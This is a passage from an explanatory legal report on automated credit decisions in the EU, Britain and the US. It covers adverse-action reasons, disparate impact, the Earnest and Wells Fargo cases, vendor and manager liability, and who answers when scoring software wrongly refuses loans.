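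The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator promised final guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September. Its 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, which suggests the final version was not yet out. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027.

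### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so the lender with 1,000 applications would no longer have to explain why it didn't hire seven reviewers.

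EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments also seem to have had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text the governments were discussing in the Council appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure.

The change had not passed by August 2026, when PPC Land still described it as a proposal. In mid-October, Rijo described the existing Article 22 as current law. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the package's separate AI part in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but that agreement did not rewrite Article 22.

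### The reward for adding a signature

These rules give firms different reasons to add a person.

| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | EU: consumer-credit rules | Britain: Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with serious effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed, with a right to review | Mostly allowed, with safeguards |
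| If a person takes a meaningful part | The rule no longer applies | The rights remain | The rule no longer applies |

Lenders have a good reason to introduce proper review, because it takes their decisions outside the prohibition in Article 22. But nominal review, in which officers sign refusals without checking them, costs much less. Fully checking 150 refusals a day would take almost six more full-time reviewers than only signing them. If each reviewer costs €60,000 a year, nominal review saves the lender about €350,000 a year.

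A fine the size of Hamburg's would cancel about 17 months of those savings. But if the lender puts the chance of such a fine at one in ten each year, the expected cost is only about €49,000 a year. Higher fines would help deter the practice, and so would more inspections, since a regulator has to check how the decision was made, not just whether someone signed it, to find the breach.

Lenders in Britain now have less reason to pretend that a person made an automated decision, because they no longer need an exception to automate refusals openly. They still have to inform customers and hear their objections, so an officer's signature can save them some work. The EU's consumer-credit rules remove that advantage for the rights they cover, since borrowers can ask for a review whether or not an officer signed, but mortgage applicants don't have those rights.

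## What must an American lender tell a refused applicant, and when is its model discriminatory?

An American lender can let software refuse an applicant without anyone reading the file. Federal credit law requires the lender to give specific reasons for the refusal and forbids it to discriminate, while European rules depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. If an officer signs off on the refusal, the American lender still has both duties, but the officer's involvement can change which reasons it must give and make it harder for applicants to sue as a group.

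Both duties come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone receives public assistance or has used their rights under consumer-credit law. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the CFPB now writes.

### Who gets a notice, and when

Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice. It must also send one within 30 days of taking adverse action on an existing account, such as closing a credit card. If it offers different terms and the applicant doesn't accept them, it has 90 days from the offer to send the notice.

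The refusal notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. If it doesn't give the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender can therefore make every refused applicant request an explanation, and some won't bother.

Businesses with revenue of up to $1 million have similar rights, but larger ones get written reasons only if they ask in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may explain its refusals orally. When a couple applies together, the lender needs to notify only one of them.

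These rules cover credit, so they don't help a customer whose bank has frozen her current account. They also don't require the lender to reconsider a refusal. An applicant can point out a mistake in the notice, but unlike the EU's new consumer-credit rules, section 1002.9 gives her no right to a human review.

### What counts as a specific reason

The lender must state the principal reason or reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to give the common answers that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or reach the qualifying score.

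Under the official commentary, the reasons must also be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for her low score, the notice must mention it. The lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, though the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help.

A lender can turn a score into reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200.

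| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Debt compared with income | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Recent applications for credit | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 30 | none (5 above) |
| Total | 142 | 202 | 60 |

The lender may give "missed payments in the past year" and "debt compared with income" as reasons, because they account for nearly all of the shortfall in the applicant's score, but it may not give "your score was below our minimum" as a reason. The lender may also compare the applicant with all applicants instead of those who just passed, which could change the order of the reasons.

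Even an acceptable reason can be too vague to reveal an error. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the lender may write only "income". An American couple in the position of the parents on leave would learn that their income was a problem, but not that the bank had used the reduced figure. It would help them more to learn how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested.

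A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if recent inquiries are among them). Those factors explain the score but may not be the reasons the lender refused, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Why an officer who only agrees can't give better reasons

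When a lender uses both a score and human judgement, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* covers applications that the score rejects, passes or leaves undecided.

| How the refusal happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score led to refusal (red) | Factors in the score |
| The applicant passed on score, but an officer refused (green) | Factors the officer reviewed |
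| The score was in the middle band, and an officer refused (yellow) | Both |

Suppose the applicant in the example has a yellow score, and an officer with 1.7 minutes for the case signs the recommended refusal. The officer has examined only the recommendation, so the only true reasons for the refusal are the factors that led the model to recommend it. If the officer adds "short time in current job" to make the letter more helpful, that reason is false, because the officer didn't consider her time in the job and it raised her score.

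A loan officer who had checked the documents might write, "We could not confirm the overtime pay on your application." That reason would tell the applicant which payslips to send, and it may be one the model could never have produced. But the officer can give it only after looking for the payslips.

The commentary doesn't address an officer who signs every refusal flagged red without reading it. The sensible reading is that the applicant was refused because of the score, so the stated reasons must come from the score. A lender that says its officers make every decision should therefore expect questions if its notices list only score factors. The officers may have considered the same factors and agreed, but a careful officer reviewing thousands of refusals would usually find other reasons in some of them.

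### Earnest's drop-down menu

Massachusetts accused a student lender, Earnest Operations, of giving refused applicants false reasons for their refusals because its staff couldn't enter or find the true ones. The allegations are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement in which Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denied breaking the law. The office announced the settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*.

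Employees who refused an applicant by hand allegedly had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational factors that the company's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. An employee whose real reason was missing picked another one.

Earnest later used a second model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to supply one. The employee could not see how the first model had reached its result, and so could only guess why it had refused the application.

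Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and to check that each reason on every notice is accurate. It must also keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years. These requirements bind only Earnest, but they would solve a problem that any lender with a fixed list of reasons could have.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars explaining how the notice rules apply to refusals based on complex algorithms. JD Supra took the first, from 2022, to mean that lenders should understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons. The second, from 2023, warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the CFPB's sample forms when it wasn't the real one. Massachusetts later accused Earnest of doing much the same with its menu of reasons.

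Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents the agency withdrew that month.

The withdrawal didn't change what a lender must tell a refused applicant. Section 1002.9 and its commentary still require specific, accurate reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to explain. But lenders lost a clear statement of how the CFPB would apply the rule, and the agency may now be less interested in enforcing it.

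### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A lender can give an applicant accurate reasons and still discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by demanding a higher score from women. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the unequal burden.

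A disparate-impact claim usually starts with a comparison of approval rates. In this invented example, a lender's model treats applicants with high debts more strictly.

| | Group A: approved / applied | Group B: approved / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 360 / 450 (80%) | 128 / 160 (80%) |
| High debt | 60 / 150 (40%) | 96 / 240 (40%) |
| All applicants | 420 / 600 (70%) | 224 / 400 (56%) |

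Group B's approval rate is 14 percentage points lower because more people in group B have high debts. The lender approves people with similar debts at the same rate in both groups, so the table gives no sign that it treats group B differently.

That answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact. If applicants are challenging the debt rule itself, comparing people with equal debts leaves out the very thing they object to. Courts use three steps to decide such claims:

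1. The applicants must show that a particular policy caused a significant disparity.
2. The lender must then rebut this or show a legitimate reason for the policy, for example that high debts predict default.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that another policy would serve the lender's purpose equally well with less effect on the group.

Suppose a second model, which also considers whether people pay their rent on time, predicts default just as accurately. It would still approve 70% of group A, but it would approve 63% of group B. The lender would struggle to justify keeping the first model, even though the second would leave a seven-point gap.

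Approval rates have other limits. With 20 applicants per group, a 14-point gap is only about three people. The rates also don't show what approved borrowers pay or count people who were discouraged from applying. Outside mortgages, lenders generally can't ask applicants their race, so they have to estimate it to compare approval rates by race.

Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, a variable that an underwriter might have found harmless. Massachusetts alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement bans the variable and requires annual tests.

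The state also criticised Earnest's use of human judgement. Until 2018, underwriters could allegedly override the model on approval and price without consistently recording why, although written policy required senior approval for exceptions. An underwriter could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest then allegedly built a second model partly or wholly to copy these earlier decisions, which would have preserved the underwriters' biases after the underwriters stopped making the decisions.

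### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Under a change to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026, disparate impact does not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB published the change on 22 April and adopted it as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The regulation had recognised disparate impact claims since 1977, as the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

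Disparate treatment is still illegal, including when a lender deliberately uses a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected one. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new commentary, which covers proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people based on protected characteristics. A manager who chooses postcodes because of their residents' race would break the rule, but the rule does not protect applicants if a model learns to penalise the same postcodes without anyone at the lender intending it.

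The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that supports disparate-impact claims under other statutes. Its opponents reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court relied on the same phrase when it recognised disparate impact in employment law. A federal appeals court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act in 1982. The CFPB's rule can't overturn that decision, but lenders can now cite the rule when they ask a court to reconsider.

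Two lawsuits seek to restore the old rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the change during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* (2026). The article predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where a majority may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

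Mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's rule doesn't affect the act, so a bank could face such a claim over a mortgage but not, under federal rules, over a car loan decided by the same model.

### State rules

Some states are keeping or adding disparate-impact rules as the federal government drops them. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a disparate-impact standard for credit decisions, while the Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate impact as a theory. New Jersey also adopted a rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, saying that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's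 new disparate-impact rule*, 2026).

The association's objection has merit if a lender closes a gap by setting different pass marks for different races, which would be disparate treatment. The objection is weaker when the lender switches to a model that predicts default equally well and harms one group less. The lender has to consider race to compare the two models, but it applies the same one to every applicant.

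In its case against Earnest, Massachusetts relied on both federal law and its own consumer-protection statute. The new Regulation B would make the federal part of its claim about the college variable harder to win, but the state could still argue that using the variable was unfair under its own law.

California comes closer to the European approach. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, an important human decision, including one about a loan. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An officer who sees only a score and clicks "agree" would fail the second condition. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use such software must start telling people about it in advance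 and usually must let them opt out or appeal to a person.

However, California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial-privacy law covers. The exempt data includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants, so the state's strict definition of human involvement may not apply to the ordinary loan refusals where it would be most useful.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. The original version would have required lenders to give applicants refused by an AI system the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 while they argued about how to change it, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what a Colorado lender must do for an applicant today.

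### Wells Fargo's human underwriters

The best-known lawsuit over automated mortgage underwriting shows how a lender can benefit from having people make the final decision. In 2020, Wells Fargo approved 47% of Black homeowners and 72% of White homeowners who applied to refinance, according to a Bloomberg analysis of federal data cited in Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision*. The bank didn't dispute the figures but said legitimate credit-related factors explained the difference.

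Black and Hispanic applicants sued the bank, accusing it of "digital redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods. They wanted to represent at least 119,100 people, but Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let them do so on 5 August 2025, in his *Order re Class Certification* (2025).

The applicants blamed a "CORE/ECS system", but the bank said CORE and ECS were separate tools. CORE guided staff through an application, and ECS consisted of two scorecards simple enough to calculate by hand. A third tool, the Risk Engine, applied tens of thousands of rules and put each application in a risk class. The bank said it told underwriters that this engine "never supersedes the judgment of the underwriter". The applicants accepted that underwriters made the final decision, but argued that some discretion didn't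 rule out disparate impact.

The applicants' main problem was proving causation. Their expert found racial gaps in approval that the key underwriting factors didn't explain, and the bank's expert largely accepted the statistics. But the applicants had no group-wide evidence of how the software produced the gaps. They said the bank itself had identified three possible stand-ins for race in its scorecard, including the number of recent credit inquiries. The judge replied that the applicants had to prove what caused the disparity.

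The underwriters' discretion also counted against the applicants. In 2011, the Supreme Court had ruled that women at Walmart couldn't sue together merely because managers' discretion over pay and promotion had led to worse results for women overall. Donato applied the same reasoning to the mortgages. If many underwriters each used their own judgement, they may have refused applicants for many different reasons, and one trial couldn't settle all the applicants' claims.

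To show that they deserved loans, the applicants narrowed their case to people whom an automated system had approved but the bank had eventually refused. This also weakened the case, because something else, possibly an underwriter, must have led to the refusals.

The judge did not decide whether the underwriters' review was meaningful, and cited no figure for how often they followed the Risk Engine. If they followed it in 99 cases out of 100, their discretion would explain very few of the differences between applicants. The bank's argument would be much stronger if they had departed from it in 40 of those 100. Even a very high rate of agreement wouldn't have been enough for the applicants, who would still have had to show which of the rules caused the gap.

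A lender that openly automates every refusal can't use this defence, since its applicants all face the same software. It could still point to the complexity of its model, as the judge did when he noted that up to 14,000 rules might have applied to a single loan. Lenders therefore have a reason to let underwriters overrule the software, even if they rarely do. But that discretion didn't protect Earnest from Massachusetts, which didn't need to assemble a class of applicants and treated the lender's poorly recorded overrides as a violation in themselves.

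Donato left Wells Fargo's request for judgment without a trial undecided, so his order did not clear the bank of discrimination. He said that any trials would concern individual applicants' claims. In May 2026, another federal judge in California approved a settlement of a separate suit by the bank's shareholders, partly over its lending practices, according to Price (2026), *Judge Lauds Wells Fargo Settlement In 'Fake' Diversity Suit*. That settlement did not decide the borrowers' claims.

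The applicants had said a payout to the whole group could reach billions of dollars, Stempel reported for Reuters. An applicant who sues alone may need an expert to analyse thousands of other people's loans to prove that a rule had a disparate impact, and this could easily cost more than she lost by being refused.

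## Who answers for the harm: the firm, the vendor, the manager or the employee?

When software wrongly refuses a loan, the lender usually answers for the decision legally, even if it bought the software and an employee signed the refusal. That doesn't guarantee the customer any compensation, because a lender can make an honest mistake about her without breaking the law.

Suppose a woman applies to an American bank for a $20,000 car loan. The bank buys its credit scores from a software vendor and refuses anyone below 640. A week earlier, the vendor changed its code and made an error like Equifax's, so her late payment from three years ago now counts as if it happened last month. Her score is 630 instead of 655. A loan officer with 1.7 minutes for the file sees the low score and a recommendation to refuse, and signs the refusal. She borrows elsewhere at 14% interest instead of 9%, which costs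 her about $3,000 more over five years. The bank wrongly refuses 400 people because of the error before anyone finds it.

| Party | Part in the refusal | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Changed the code | Good: it could have run the old and new versions on the same files |
| Bank | Relied on the score | Good: it could have compared this week's scores with last month's |
| Manager in charge of lending | Chose the vendor and the number of reviewers | Fair: the manager could have made sure that someone compared the scores |
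| Loan officer | Signed the refusal | Poor: the score and the recommendation agreed, and there was no time to look further |

### The bank keeps its duties when it buys a score

US regulators issued guidance in June 2023 on banks' use of outside suppliers. According to the National Law Review, they stressed that using a supplier "does not diminish or remove banking organizations' responsibilities" to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance isn't binding, but banks must still obey the underlying laws. If the vendor had deliberately designed its score to count against women, or the bank's letter had given a false reason, the bank couldn't have defended itself by blaming the vendor.

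In this case, though, it is hard to find a duty that the bank broke. If its letter gives "a missed payment in the past year" as the reason, it accurately states why the bank refused her, even though that reason rests on an error. Nothing suggests discrimination, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't require a lender to judge every applicant correctly.

In September 2026, banking regulators proposed new guidance on third-party risk management to replace the 2023 guidance, which stays in effect until the new version is final. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for the actions of suppliers carrying out regulated banking activities, but examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk.

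The proposal would also change which suppliers banks have to watch most closely. The 2023 guidance includes those whose work significantly affects customers. Under the proposal, a supplier would be higher-risk if a disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. The faulty score cost 400 customers money without clearly doing either, so a bank could reasonably put the score's vendor in a lower category.

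### The model-risk guidance of April 2026

Banks also have guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the guidance banks had followed since 2011, with OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's numbering).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes how a careful bank tests a model before using it, compares its output with what later happens, and keeps watching for changes. The bank also arranges "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and influential enough to get the model changed. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that followed them closely would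 have had a good chance of noticing a sudden drop in its applicants' scores.

However, regulators do not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe banking. The bank in the example could therefore skip the weekly comparison of scores without consequences from regulators if the only result was the loss of 400 customers.

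The guidance also leaves out much of the software that makes decisions about customers. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory, so it might not cover a points system like Bank of America's, where staff chose the threshold by judgement. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, and the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

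The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the old rules fitted such systems badly but objects that the regulators removed those rules without replacing them. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test these systems. The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework for these systems, described in National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026).

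Even a bank that follows the guidance fully may miss the harm to the refused woman. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and most of its examples, such as financial losses and errors in financial statements, are problems for the bank itself. A wrongful refusal costs the bank only some interest, and comparing predictions with outcomes won't reveal the mistake, because a refused applicant never gets a loan to repay.

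### When the vendor has duties of its own

A vendor can owe the applicant duties directly if it counts as a creditor. Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including by setting the terms. A vendor can therefore qualify without lending any money, depending on how much of the decision the bank has handed over to it.

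| What the vendor does | Does it take part in the credit decision? |
|---|---|
| Sells a score, while the bank sets the threshold | Probably not |
| Sets the threshold and recommends a refusal, which the bank nearly always accepts | Arguably |
| Writes the lending policy and sets the price, while the bank supplies the money | Almost certainly |

In the second arrangement, the vendor could cite the officer's signature as evidence that the bank made the decision. An applicant could answer that the officer accepted whatever the vendor recommended. The SCHUFA judgment supports a similar argument under European data protection law, because it places duties on a company whose score the lender relies on heavily. Regulation B has no equivalent test of how heavily a lender relies on a score.

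Under Regulation B, a vendor that counts as a creditor is also not liable for the bank's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the transaction. Even a vendor that is fully a creditor has only the same duties to the woman in the example as the bank does, which are to give her honest reasons and not to discriminate against her.

She would have a better claim if the vendor were a credit bureau. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires bureaus to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and Sergio Ramirez relied on that duty when he sued TransUnion over the terrorist alert. But a company that only supplies software for a bank to run may not count as one. Many lenders assess home loans with software from Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company. A couple had sold their home for less than they owed on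 it, and the software recorded the sale as a foreclosure. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that Fannie Mae was not a credit bureau because it had supplied a tool for lenders to use.

### What contracts and insurance leave unpaid

The bank could try to recover its costs from the vendor. According to American Banker's article, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, though the article gives no source and a large bank may be able to negotiate better terms. If the bank pays each of the 400 applicants $3,000, it spends $1.2 million. Under such a cap, if it pays the vendor $200,000 a year, it can recover at most $200,000 and has to bear the other $1 million itself.

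The cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent the mistake. Apart from the risk of losing customers, the vendor has no financial reason to spend much more than $200,000 per client on preventing it. The cap doesn't bind the applicants, who never signed the contract, but that helps them only if they have a legal claim against the vendor.

Insurance may not cover the difference. Since 1 January 2026, according to American Banker, American insurers have been able to add standard wording to commercial general liability policies that excludes generative AI. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry, issued it. The exclusion wouldn't affect an ordinary credit score, but it could matter if a language model had written the refusal letter. However, general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so a bank would more often claim on its professional liability policy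 over a customer's lost loan. The article gives no evidence about exclusions in those policies.

The article also cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Very few people used it in 2021, so the increase is a poor guide to how often a bank will face such a lawsuit.

The regulators' 2026 proposal on outside suppliers also addresses insurance and indemnification, a supplier's promise to cover certain losses. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that a bank could accept some remaining risk when reducing it is impractical or the bank has few alternatives. This can be sensible when the risk is to the bank's own money, but it is harder to justify when the risk falls on applicants who don't know that the vendor exists.

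### The manager's reasonable steps

In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks and other financial firms to tell regulators which senior person is responsible for which part of the business. A regulator can penalise one of these managers if it shows that the firm broke a regulatory requirement in that manager's area of responsibility, and that the manager failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.

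The regime treats software like any other way of running a business. According to Mondaq (2026), the PRA has confirmed that firms should record material uses of AI as part of the relevant senior manager's responsibilities, and that this manager should understand the models and their data well enough to assess the risks. The article suggests steps such as checking suppliers before buying from them, employing people with the right skills, reviewing the system after it goes live, and making sure staff report bad results to management.

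If the bank in the example were British, its lending manager could argue that having officers sign every refusal was a reasonable step to prevent mistakes. But the manager also assigned four reviewers to handle 1,000 files a day, so it would be hard to argue that anyone expected them to find errors. The manager would have a much better defence if they had ordered a weekly comparison of scores and could show what happened when the scores changed, even if the comparison had missed this fault.

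The PRA has applied a test of reasonable steps to bought-in technology, though not to AI. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a supplier in the same corporate group, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB got sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready. A lending manager who accepts a vendor's word that new code works takes a similar risk.

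The regime is a limited remedy for customers. A manager can't be liable for failing to prevent a breach if the firm has broken no requirement, and a regulator's fine doesn't go to the people the mistake harmed.

American regulators have no equivalent regime for banks, but they sometimes penalise individual managers. U.S. Bank capped alerts from its transaction-monitoring software to match the number of investigators it employed. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 because he had not done enough after colleagues warned him about the problem.

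### The nearest employee

Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" predicts that blame will fall much lower down. She compares a person who works with an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the moral crumple zone, in EPIC's summary of her work, protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

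The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* explains that control over a system is spread among many people, but both the law and ordinary intuition still look for one individual to blame. Elish's examples, listed by Naughton, include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car, but none comes from finance.

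The public record in finance mostly contradicts the "crumple zone" prediction that employees will take the blame for automated systems they barely control. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million over the mistaken share order, and their notices imposed no penalty on the trader. The trader also had more control than the prediction assumes, since the screen offered a "Cancel all" button. Patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the refusals. Bank of America paid for its own monitoring failures. LaFontaine doesn't fit the prediction either, because he was a senior executive whom colleagues had warned.

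Financial law directs blame towards firms because they have the money and most of the duties. Hardly anyone who reads about a wrongly refused loan pictures the loan officer, as they would picture the driver or pilot when reading about a crash.

Public cases don't show what happens inside firms. A bank that dismisses an officer for approving bad loans against the system's advice has no reason to announce it. Researchers could use personnel records to compare how often firms discipline staff who overrode a recommendation with how often they discipline staff who accepted a wrong one.

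A firm can also defend itself by arguing that its employees made the decisions, without accusing them of a mistake. Wells Fargo's underwriters had discretion to depart from the software, which helped the bank persuade a judge that the applicants couldn't sue as a group. Uber made a similar argument about its team in Kraków and failed.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal

Legal responsibility sometimes depends on what a person knew, which is a problem when nobody was involved at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades between two programs.

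Quoine ran a trading platform and placed most of the orders that kept its market going. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to make a related update. Its program could then no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days, the existing orders ran out. The platform then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

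The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally based its prices on the orders on the platform. When there were too few, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades weren't binding because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. To succeed, it had to show that B2C2 had known of the mistake, or should have known and had behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

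The majority of the judges looked instead at what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known. They asked whether, when he wrote the software, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the preset price, and whether he meant to exploit this. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this and also held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

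One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have thought if he had known what was happening. Boonen had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that nobody agrees to be bound by a computer's obvious malfunction.

The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, since a completed trade will usually stand. Mance's approach is closer to how people treat an obvious mistake when they deal with each other directly. His test would also give firms less reason to avoid human supervision of their software, because they couldn't benefit from the lack of it.

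The majority's reasoning suggests where to look for knowledge of a fault, although a refused loan isn't a contract and an American court wouldn't have to follow a Singaporean decision. The loan officer who signed knew nothing useful, and the vendor's programmer made an honest error. But the majority also held that knowledge gained after the programming counts, up to the moment the contract is made. Suppose an analyst at the bank notices on Tuesday that scores have dropped, and the bank keeps using them until Friday. By the same logic, the bank has a much weaker excuse for the refusals after Tuesday than for the earlier ones.

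The judges limited their approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what someone programmed them to do. A credit model that has learned from past loans may also give the same applicant the same score every time, but no programmer chose how much each fact should count. A court would therefore learn little by asking what the programmer intended, and more by asking what the bank knew about the model's results.

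### Does automation leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what they can predict and control, and the makers and users of such a machine can't fully predict or control what it will do.

Under most of the law that applies to financial firms, a firm can be held responsible for a model's decisions even if nobody could have predicted them. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out that using AI changes neither a bank's legal obligations nor the standard for breaching them. A lender must give accurate reasons for a refusal, whether or not it was predictable, and a firm that can't predict its model's decisions can choose not to use the model. Regulators also don't always have to identify the employee at fault. FinCEN fined Bank of America without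 having to decide which employee was most at fault for the 20-point threshold, and Massachusetts settled with Earnest without naming the person who left items off the drop-down menu.

The reply doesn't help the woman who paid $3,000 too much for her car loan. The bank gave her its real reason and didn't discriminate. The vendor may be neither a creditor nor a credit bureau. A British manager would be liable only if the firm had broken a requirement, and the officer followed instructions. Three of the four parties could have prevented the mistake, yet she may have no claim against any of them. Automation didn't create this gap, because a bank clerk who misread a date 50 years ago might have owed her nothing either, but it spread the mistake to 400 files instead of one.

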